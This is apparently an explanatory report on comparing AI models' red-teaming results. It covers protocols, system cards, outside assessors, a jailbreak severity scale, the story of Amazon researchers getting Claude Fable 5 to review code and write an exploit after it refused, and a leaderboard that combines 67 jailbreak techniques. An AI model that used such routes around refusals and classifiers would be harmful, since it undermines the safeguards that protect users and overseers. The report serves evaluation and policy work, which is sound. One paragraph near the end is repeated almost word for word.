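The company runs both of its red teams, so it can give them the same hours, judge and control. It can't set these for the tests that developers run before they release a model. Developers have never agreed on a common protocol, meaning the written rules on attackers, access, budget, stopping, scoring and reporting. If the company relied on the red-teaming results published by the developers of Models A and B instead of running its own exercise, it could compare them only if both developers had followed much the same rules.

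### Six early exercises

The six public cases that Feffer and colleagues studied involved models from Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and an event at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organizations ran a single round of testing, while others used the first round to decide what to examine in the next. Most looked for "harmful" behavior in general, but one exercise focused on national security.

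Two of the exercises, including the one for GPT-4, lasted six or seven months, while crowdworkers and conference visitors spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task. Even these figures are hard to compare, because the months are calendar time and the minutes are time spent working. The crowdworkers and visitors could only send prompts and read the replies, whereas some experts also received versions of the model without its guardrails.

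Reporting differed just as much. Organizers published examples of the harmful behavior they found for only three of the six exercises. They usually disclosed what they paid crowdworkers but not what their experts cost, and none reported total spending. Every exercise revealed problems, but no developer held back its model as a result. Developers often described their fixes so briefly that Feffer and colleagues couldn't tell whether the fixes worked.

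The research literature was no more uniform. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 papers by method and found 20 that relied on people alone, 42 that used both people and AI, 14 that used a search program and 28 that attacked a particular part of a system. Two-thirds of the 104 papers dealt only with harms that people may disagree about, such as hate speech.

Six cases are a small sample, and they include only what companies chose to disclose. But Anthropic, itself a developer, described the same problem in *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024). It wrote that developers might use different techniques for the same threat model, and that two developers using the same technique might apply it quite differently. Anthropic concluded that this made it hard to compare the safety of different systems objectively, and it asked governments to fund NIST to write technical standards.

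### Two system cards from 2026

Developers now publish much more about their red-teaming. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 both report attack success rates for several different numbers of attempts, which few of the early exercises did. The table compares the two cards' main tests for jailbreaks and prompt injections.

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) |
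|---|---|---|
| Attackers include | Attacking models, four private red-teaming organizations, and 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan | An automated attacker, and 1,130 attacks from a competition |
| Stated effort | About 200,000 GPU-hours of automated search; up to 15 attempts per scenario with Gray Swan's attacks | 200 attempts per scenario by the automated attacker; up to 15 with the competition attacks |
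| Usual measure | Share of attacks resisted | Share of attacks that succeeded |
| Extra safeguards | Off in the jailbreak tests, on in Gray Swan's | On in some tests, off in others |
| Baseline | Mainly GPT-5.6 Sol | Mainly Opus 4.8, with other companies' models on the competition attacks |

The difference in measures is the easiest to deal with. In its test with adaptive attackers, OpenAI counts Astra as successful only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n attempts. Subtracting Astra's success rate from 100% gives the attack success rate for n attempts. However, the choice of measure affects how large an improvement looks. OpenAI reports that resistance to one kind of prompt injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18.

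The difference in attackers is harder to correct for. With 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra in OpenAI's card and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 in Anthropic's. That fourfold gap may not come from robustness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both cards, and its rate with 15 attempts is 27.0% in one and 20.0% in the other. The two sets of attacks may differ in difficulty, or the two companies may have tested Sol with different safeguards. Opus 5 could still be the more robust model, since its lead over Astra is large. But attacks carry over unevenly from one model to another, so readers can't use Sol's two rates to convert one card's results into the other's.

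Earlier cards had even less in common. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* compares three figures on prompt injection. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.5 prevented 96% of attacks when using tools. OpenAI gave its o3 and o4-mini models a score of 0.86 for obeying the right instructions when two sets conflicted. Fujitsu found GPT-5 vulnerable to about 20% of the injections it tried. VentureBeat suggests the gap shows that Anthropic's models are better hardened, but the three numbers can't support that conclusion because, as VentureBeat notes, the metrics and methods differ.

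Omissions from developers' cards also limit comparison. OpenAI's public account of Astra's safeguards summarizes an internal report and leaves out details that might help attackers. To test its biological safeguards, OpenAI wrote three scenarios, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker, and showed them only to selected outsiders. Readers therefore can't check whether another developer's testers had a similar attacker in mind.

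### The usual baseline

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research non-profit FAR.AI in July 2026, says that developers usually describe their safeguards in their own terms, by comparing a model with its previous version. This shows whether the model has improved but not how it compares with competitors. FAR.AI had reason to emphasize the problem because it was launching a ranking, but developers' system cards mostly support its claim. Anthropic compares Sonnet 5 with Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI compares Astra mainly with Sol.

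Even when one developer tests both a model and its predecessor, the comparison can put the predecessor at a disadvantage. OpenAI generated its fixed set of jailbreak prompts with attacker models instructed to get past GPT models, and it says it expected GPT-5.5 and Sol to do badly because the prompts were designed to jailbreak earlier models. In OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. If OpenAI collected those prompts in the same way, part of the gap comes from how it chose them. Astra's improvement against adaptive attackers that OpenAI kept out of its training is better evidence of progress.

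### What outside assessors may see and publish

An outside assessor could apply one protocol at several companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both gave outside assessors more access, but on different terms and to answer different questions.

In October, Anthropic began giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, nearly the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so Anthropic shows this material to evaluators, who publish their evidence and conclusions. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions. Anthropic's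 other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how those terms work in practice, although it examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research and wasn't a red-teaming exercise. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, so readers at least know how much they are taking on trust.

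In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and METR. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out general protocols for them, covering scope, disputes and publication, but each assessor has its own task. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

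Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors.

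For someone comparing models, the choice of questions matters more than the redactions. METR works with both companies, but its autumn report on Anthropic covered the pace of research, while at OpenAI it will look for misaligned behavior in one large training run and test the monitoring. None of OpenAI's four assessments is designed to measure how hard it is for a customer to jailbreak the finished product. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, said of Anthropic's arrangement that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

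### Different products need different tests

Protocols may vary partly because developers are guarding against different attackers. OpenAI tests how Astra treats users under 18, for whom it has stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and romantic roleplay. A developer that sells only to businesses would have little use for that test.

Products also handle suspicious requests differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* explains that when the company's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. Astra has a more cautious setting for accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. To share a protocol, developers would have to agree on whether a harmful answer from Opus 4.8 counts against Fable 5, and which kind of account a tester of Astra should use. Neither question has an obvious answer, and different answers could change the ranking.

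Differences between products explain why developers test for different harms, but they don't explain why developers test for the same threat in different ways. Both companies test whether hidden instructions can take over a model while it is writing code, yet they use different attacks and different numbers of attempts. Anthropic's complaint in 2024 was also about variation within a single threat model.

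Testers' different backgrounds may have contributed to the lack of a common protocol. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public red-teaming both to the work of security professionals, which has military and cybersecurity roots, and to public issues, such as hacking and content moderation, that led technology companies to enlist ordinary users as testers. People trained to find one serious vulnerability would probably not write the same protocol as people asked to report whatever troubles them.

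### Secret attacks and stale ones

Developers also have good reason to keep successful attacks to themselves. Criminals have already used jailbreaks, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, and researchers have built universal ones from simple techniques that anyone can find. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* treats universal jailbreaks like other security holes, so the developer hears about them before the public does. Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants all its assessors to allow time for repairs before they publish. This delay protects users, but a published finding may describe a system that no longer exists.

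Publishing an attack also lets developers train against it, and a company can do the same with an attack it keeps private. OpenAI uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train its models against prompt injections and to test them, and Astra scores 99.99% on one of these tests. If every developer adopted GPT-Red as the standard attacker, OpenAI's models would have had far more training against it than other developers' models.

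The need for secrecy justifies withholding prompts, but not the number of testers, their hours or their budget. Feffer and colleagues considered the cost of an exercise fairly safe to disclose, yet no organization in their study disclosed it in full. A third party can also keep the attacks secret and run them on every developer's models, as MLCommons does with its secret benchmark prompts.

A protocol that listed particular attacks would need constant revision, because even secret attacks go out of date. OpenAI has retired two of its older prompt-injection tests because recent models pass nearly every item, and it warns readers not to compare Astra's results with scores from earlier cards. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its tests of long conversations to keep up with new kinds of attack, and for Opus 5 it added a set of conversations about elections.

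Updating the attacks makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's, but it doesn't prevent two developers from using the same new attacks in the same month. OpenAI handles the problem for its own models by also running each new test on the old model. A shared protocol could do the same, or it could standardize the attackers' hours and access and let them use whatever attacks were current. Different launch dates would still complicate comparisons, since a model released in March would face older attacks than one released in September unless someone tested it again.

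Case-by-case negotiation explains much of the variety among outside assessments, because each organization agrees its own scope, duration and rights. But it can't explain why developers' internal tests differ, since a developer needs nobody's permission to adopt a competitor's internal rules.

### Who gains from a comparison

A developer that compares its model with a competitor's may find that the competitor's is safer and have to publish that result. If it compares the model with its own predecessor, the worst it is likely to find is no improvement. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid shared tests, but the motive is hard to prove because companies don't announce why they left out a comparison.

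If developers follow this incentive, they will mostly use their own older models as baselines and will publish comparisons with competitors when they expect to win. FAR.AI's observation fits the first prediction, and Anthropic's test with the 1,130 competition attacks, in which Opus 5 did far better than Sol, fits the second. But a single example is weak evidence, and a developer without this incentive might have published the same result.

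Developers also have innocent reasons to compare a new model with its predecessor. Before launching it, they need to know whether it is worse than the one customers already have. A developer can test its own older model with the safeguards on or off, but it usually has to test a competitor's through the public service, where it doesn't control the safeguards. Companies have also sometimes acted against the supposed incentive. Anthropic called for common standards in 2024, and in 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models and published the results.

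Self-interest therefore seems to explain the choice of baseline well, but not the many small differences in method, which would probably arise even among well-meaning teams if nobody had to coordinate them. Feffer and colleagues argue that, because of a related conflict of interest, a company's internal red team may never recommend blocking a release, while outside teams, which might, often lack the power to block one.

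### What the rules require

Governments could coordinate a common protocol, but so far they have mostly asked developers to test and report without saying how. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers of high-risk models to share all their red-teaming results with the government, as Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) noted. The order also directed federal agencies to write guidelines for red-teaming, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its 2024 profile on generative AI recommends red-teaming and describes several kinds of team, but it doesn't specify how many hours testers should spend, what access they should have or how to score the results. NIST's draft guidelines of January 2026 cover only automated benchmarks.

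The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a protocol. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools", and must carry out and document adversarial testing, but the Act doesn't supply the protocols. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which lists red-teaming as one of several acceptable methods, alongside benchmarks and studies of how much a model helps people. Developers choose which methods to use, but the methods must suit the model and the risk.

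California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also summarize their assessments of those risks and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if they describe and justify the redactions. Because the law concerns disclosure, a developer could comply whether it gave its red team ten hours or sixty.

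Voluntary agreements don't set a common protocol either. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Transluce follows, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, such as having a policy on disclosing vulnerabilities, but two evaluators could meet those conditions and still attack a model in completely different ways.

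### The case against a required protocol

The main argument for leaving red-teaming unregulated is that a fixed procedure can become a checklist. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming revealed harmful behavior in all six of their cases that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They also write that specific instructions steer testers towards problems the organizers already expect, while vague ones may produce findings that have little to do with real use. A legal requirement would push every developer towards specific instructions, and all of them might then miss the same new failure.

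Another objection to a common protocol is that it may be too early for one. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming*, based on a December 2024 workshop, observes that evaluation methods haven't kept pace with changes in AI. A rule written then could easily have required tests that today's models pass without difficulty. Developers also can't sensibly standardize tests for a threat that nobody understands yet. In Anthropic's 2024 account, experts first probe a model in an ad hoc way, adopt more regular methods as they come to understand the threat, and only then have a language model generate hundreds or thousands of variations for an automated test.

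These objections apply strongly to a protocol that prescribes the attacks, but much less to one that fixes the testers' hours, access, stopping rule and scoring and lets them choose the attacks, as the company could do with its own two teams. The EU code calls for some open-ended testing, so a rule can require exploration. Developers might still treat the required hours as all they need to do. Ofcom's experts said some firms are so eager to release a product that they don't act on their red team's findings. Such firms would be unlikely to pay for extra weeks of searching.

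A lighter requirement would standardize how developers report red-teaming without standardizing the tests themselves. Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organizers to answer before, during and after an exercise. The questions cover which version of the model the team attacked, whether its resources resembled those of a real adversary, how much time and money it used, and whether anyone could reproduce the work. Developers could answer nearly all of these without revealing any attacks. If the developers of Models A and B had done so, the company might have learned that one team worked for sixty hours and the other for ten. It would then have known not to rank the models by their findings, though it still wouldn't know what the second team would have found in another fifty hours.

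## What goes wrong when models are compared on red-teaming findings

Buyers, journalists and governments compare models on published failures, though they rarely know how much searching went into finding them. They tend to assume mistakenly that the model with more reported failures is less safe, that a model with none is safe, and that a failure found in one model sets it apart from the others. The third assumption was central to a dispute in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw its newest model, Claude Fable 5, three days after releasing it.

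### More reported failures

Suppose outsiders have reported 30 jailbreaks of Model A and 3 of Model B. Model A looks ten times worse. But Model A's developer pays for reports, so 1,000 people have tried to break it, while only 50 have bothered with Model B. That is 3 jailbreaks for every 100 people who tried Model A and 6 for every 100 who tried Model B. (These numbers are invented.)

Developers differ in how easy they make it to report a jailbreak. In August 2026, AI Frontiers described OpenAI and Anthropic as the only developers of frontier models with any concrete way to report one. Both run bounty programs for jailbreaks that produce material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. We should expect more reports about their models for that reason alone.

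Strict safeguards can also raise the number of jailbreaks found. A jailbreak gets past a safeguard, so a request that the model already answers doesn't need one. If Model A refuses 100 kinds of request about computer security, and Model B refuses 20 of those and answers the other 80, attackers can look for jailbreaks in five times as many kinds of request on Model A.

### No reported failures

A clean record may only mean that testers didn't search for long or weren't skilled enough to find anything. 0DIN, which keeps a catalog of jailbreaks, counted 130 that worked on Anthropic's Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. It takes the decline as evidence that each release is harder to break. But Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing, and 0DIN expects that count to rise. The fall from 130 to 91 is better evidence of progress, provided 0DIN put similar effort into testing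 both models.

People also tend to read more into a clean result than the testers claimed. Before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AISI, private organizations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. That was good evidence about universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic warned at the time that narrower ones probably existed, and Amazon's researchers found one within days.

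### A failure found in only one model

Suppose a red team gets Model A to recommend a dangerous dose of a common painkiller, and a company using Model A switches to Model B, which nobody has tested on the same question. If Model B gives the same advice, the company has paid to switch without making its customers any safer.

The company could have sent the same conversation to Model B first. If Model B also failed, the finding would be no reason to prefer Model B. If Model B passed, the company would still need someone to adapt the attack to it, because attacks developed on one model often fail on another for reasons that have little to do with safety.

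### The incentive to search less

If customers and regulators punish developers for the failures they report, a developer can protect itself by testing less. In the earlier example of two identical models, stopping after ten hours instead of sixty more than halves the chance that the developer finds a failure to report, but the flaw remains in the model and others can still find it.

A developer could also search thoroughly but publish less, or define a successful attack more narrowly. Outside testers might also become more cautious if a report could take a business partner's product off the market. There is little direct evidence of how often any of this happens, since a developer that cut its testing for this reason would be unlikely to announce it. Developers also have a strong reason to keep searching, because they want to find serious flaws before criminals do. But AI Frontiers reports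 that developers dispute the severity of findings from even well-connected outside researchers, and don't guarantee that they will act on them.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026, alongside Mythos 5, which it gave to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers they flag as dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

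Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then tested those safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review their report, gives the fullest outside account of it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers used open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers found a way around the refusal. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the model then identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), Moussouris told the Washington Examiner that the report discussed no new vulnerabilities in real code.

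Moussouris says the researchers tested three models, Fable 5, Mythos and Opus. All three are Anthropic's, and she mentions no other developer's model. The report could therefore show a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but not whether competitors' models would have done better.

Amazon notified Anthropic of the jailbreak. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including other companies'.

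The next day, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act, and that evening the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The order barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

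Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product with hundreds of millions of users. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said that applying that standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The objection is strong, though limited, because testers find jailbreaks in practically every model they examine closely.

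Over the next two weeks, Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code for exploiting one of the vulnerabilities. Anthropic had a large financial stake in this result, but it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government. CyberScoop also reports that the capabilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

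Anthropic's first statement adds that other public models could find these vulnerabilities without a jailbreak. Those models didn't refuse the task, so there was no jailbreak to record against them. Someone comparing models by their jailbreaks would have rated Fable 5 worse for giving help that took some effort to get, even though its competitors gave the same help on request.

### Why the government treated Fable 5 differently

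The best argument for the government's decision is that a safeguard failure matters more when the model has more dangerous capabilities, even if other models fail in the same way. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that an administration official told Axios other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. Any model at that level or above would have to go through the administration. On this view, it didn't matter that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because GPT-5.5 had nothing as dangerous behind its safeguards.

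Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic's response. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused. He found it inconsistent that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon but called a bypass of its safeguards minor. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) gives his account, along with a report that the White House suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised that suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak. A source close to Anthropic also denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said the government had first demanded the withdrawal without giving details.

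The armory argument still needs evidence that the jailbreak could lead to the dangerous capabilities, and the accounts conflict on this. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of the abilities unique to Mythos, and Moussouris, who read Amazon's report, describes only routine defensive work. CyberScoop makes a weaker claim than Fox, that Amazon's report convinced officials more serious jailbreaks were on the way.

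That is a reasonable fear, but the Amazon finding alone is weak support for it. Anthropic's classifiers block many low-risk requests as a margin of safety, and it is easier to get them to allow one of those than a dangerous request. Anthropic had also told the government several times about the planned release, and a source close to the company says the government didn't object. If officials were concerned about Mythos' capabilities, they had known about those before June 9. Amazon's finding showed them that the safeguards were imperfect, which Anthropic had already said.

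Many outside experts thought the government had made a mistake. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that dozens of security professionals signed an open letter arguing that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris acknowledged that the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence about the models they use at work than about this jailbreak. Senator Mark Warner criticized the lack of clear rules and consistent standards, though he thinks export restrictions on frontier models may sometimes be justified.

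The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. Tom's Hardware points out that a classifier tuned to one known technique does nothing to stop undiscovered ones. According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

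The government later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model, which suggests that it was concerned about capability and not only about Anthropic. In late July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reported the results of a test that FAR.AI had run on four models. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards on Fable 5 and Sol withstood the attacks. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, so the test doesn't show how the June version would have done. But a buyer who had switched from Fable 5 to Grok 4.5 because of the June headlines would have ended up with weaker safeguards.

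### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

During the dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to say how serious the jailbreak was. In July, Anthropic published an early draft of a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Assessors score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | Low score | High score |
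|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do as much | Even experts work much faster |
| Breadth of capability gain | Works on a single vulnerability | Works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Takes skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

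The sum of the scores gives one of five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when a jailbreak has no near-term fix or becomes worse in combination with another, but they can't lower it.

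Anthropic illustrates the capability axis with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have scored well above zero because it gave attackers something new. If a jailbroken model did the same today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner now detects Log4Shell.

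A jailbreak's severity level can also go up when someone publishes a technique that had been secret, because publication raises its discoverability score. Two ratings from different months are therefore hard to compare unless someone rescores both against the same set of tools.

If Anthropic's tests of other models were right, the Amazon jailbreak would score at or near zero for capability gain on Anthropic's scale. The scale conveniently favors Anthropic's side of the argument, but its principle is sound. Applying it in June would have forced both sides to say what an attacker could do with this jailbreak that they couldn't do without it. That wouldn't have settled the dispute entirely, because officials who saw the jailbreak as a sign of worse to come were worried about future findings, which a score for this one doesn't cover.

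In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own version, which grades jailbreaks on capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble those in Anthropic's draft. The clearest difference is who proposed them, since competitors may be more willing to adopt an industry body's scale than a single developer's. Both proposals resemble CVSS, the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, and Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* draws lessons from two decades of experience with such scores.

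### Comparing findings, not models

A severity scale makes individual findings more comparable. If the same assessors rate a jailbreak of Model A as CJS-1 and a jailbreak of Model B as the more severe CJS-3 in the same week, the company has good reason to deal with the Model B jailbreak first. Three reports about Model A might also matter less than one about Model B.

The company can't use the ratings to determine which model is safer, because they cover only the jailbreaks that someone found. If each model has one CJS-3 jailbreak but Model A's team searches for longer, Model A is more likely to get the worse rating even though the two are equally vulnerable.

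Averaging the ratings wouldn't help. If a developer finds one CJS-3 jailbreak and then nine at CJS-1, its average falls from 3 to 1.2 even though the CJS-3 jailbreak remains.

The scale also measures danger more than the strength of safeguards. A weak model with no safeguards might never be rated above CJS-0, since nothing it does would take an attacker beyond existing tools. That rating is a fair description of the danger, but it isn't evidence that the developer is good at preventing jailbreaks or that its next, more capable model will get the same results.

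### How public graders use red-teaming evidence

Organizations that grade AI developers have to decide whether to penalize a company for what its red team finds or give it credit for searching. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives credit for searching. For its Summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Most of the red-teaming evidence falls under Risk Assessment, whose indicators include tests for dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release, independent review and bounties for reporting vulnerabilities. These concern the quality of the process, so a company gets credit for running a bounty program, but the index has no indicator for how few jailbreaks the program turns up.

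The index does count models' performance on the four sets of fixed benchmarks in its Current Harms area, such as Stanford's HELM Safety. Treating benchmarks differently from red-teaming is sensible because all the companies' models can be tested on the same benchmark, while each company follows its own rules for red-teaming.

Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI led in Risk Assessment because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a range of outside testers, although Anthropic and Google DeepMind also got a C+ there. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, six days before Fable 5's release, so the episode didn't affect the grades.

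Grading the process gives developers a reason to test more and disclose more, which counteracts the incentive to search less. But the experts rely on public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies answered, so a company that tests thoroughly in private may get a poor grade. The grades also apply to companies rather than to individual models, and a company with an excellent process can still release a model that is easy to jailbreak.

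Other graders run the tests themselves and score the results. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines four public evaluations with a new test of whether models keep refusing under common adversarial techniques. Models also have to answer harmless requests, so they can't get a high score by refusing everything.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often models' safeguards fail against jailbreak attacks, some of which last several turns. Its tests on chemical and biological weapons each cover 54 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private. On requests for help with chemical weapons, the failure rate was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. These figures are more useful to a buyer than the two developers' own red-teaming reports would be, because one organization tested both models. But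 they measure failure on a single attempt, and the gap could be larger, smaller or reversed for an attacker who keeps trying.

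## Tests that give every model the same attacker

Red-teaming results can be compared across models if every model faces the same attacker with the same goals, budget and judge, even if the prompts differ. Several organizations now test many developers' models with a common attacker. Most of them also fix the attacks in advance, which makes the results easier to compare but misses many of the weaknesses an attacker could find by adapting to each model.

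Several organizations now use the same attacker to test models from many developers. Most also fix the attacks in advance, which makes the results easier to compare but misses much of what an attacker could find by adapting to each model.

### One toolkit, four models

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes how FAR.AI tested the four models on its July 2026 leaderboard. FAR.AI collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote software to combine them. The software chose 1,000 combinations at random from more than 100 million possibilities, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500 from the same techniques. FAR.AI then used all 1,500 attacks on each model.

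The attacks had to get models to help with harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. FAR.AI wrote 72 requests for each domain, but trying every attack on every request would have cost too much. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then tested the more successful attacks on 24 other requests, and used all 72 only for attacks that passed both rounds. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least three quarters of the requests in a domain.

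| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

In this test, a model's responses determined which attacks FAR.AI tested further, but not what the attacks contained. Timm and colleagues left out methods that use a model's replies to search for a better prompt, because these cost too much to run at this scale. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The leaderboard is therefore closer to a benchmark made of attacks than to red-teaming.

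FAR.AI's test also compares finished products, which stop harmful requests in different ways. When FAR.AI sent its requests without any jailbreak, Fable 5's service blocked all of them before the model began to answer. Sol's service blocked most of the requests about biology and cybersecurity but almost none of those about chemistry, which the model itself refused. Comparing products is reasonable because an attacker cares only about whether a request succeeds. But FAR.AI sent no harmless requests, so a service that blocked every question about chemistry would have got a perfect score in that domain.

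### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI's cost estimate is roughly a product of three quantities:

cost ≈ price per attempt × number of attacks tried before one works × attempts needed to test each attack

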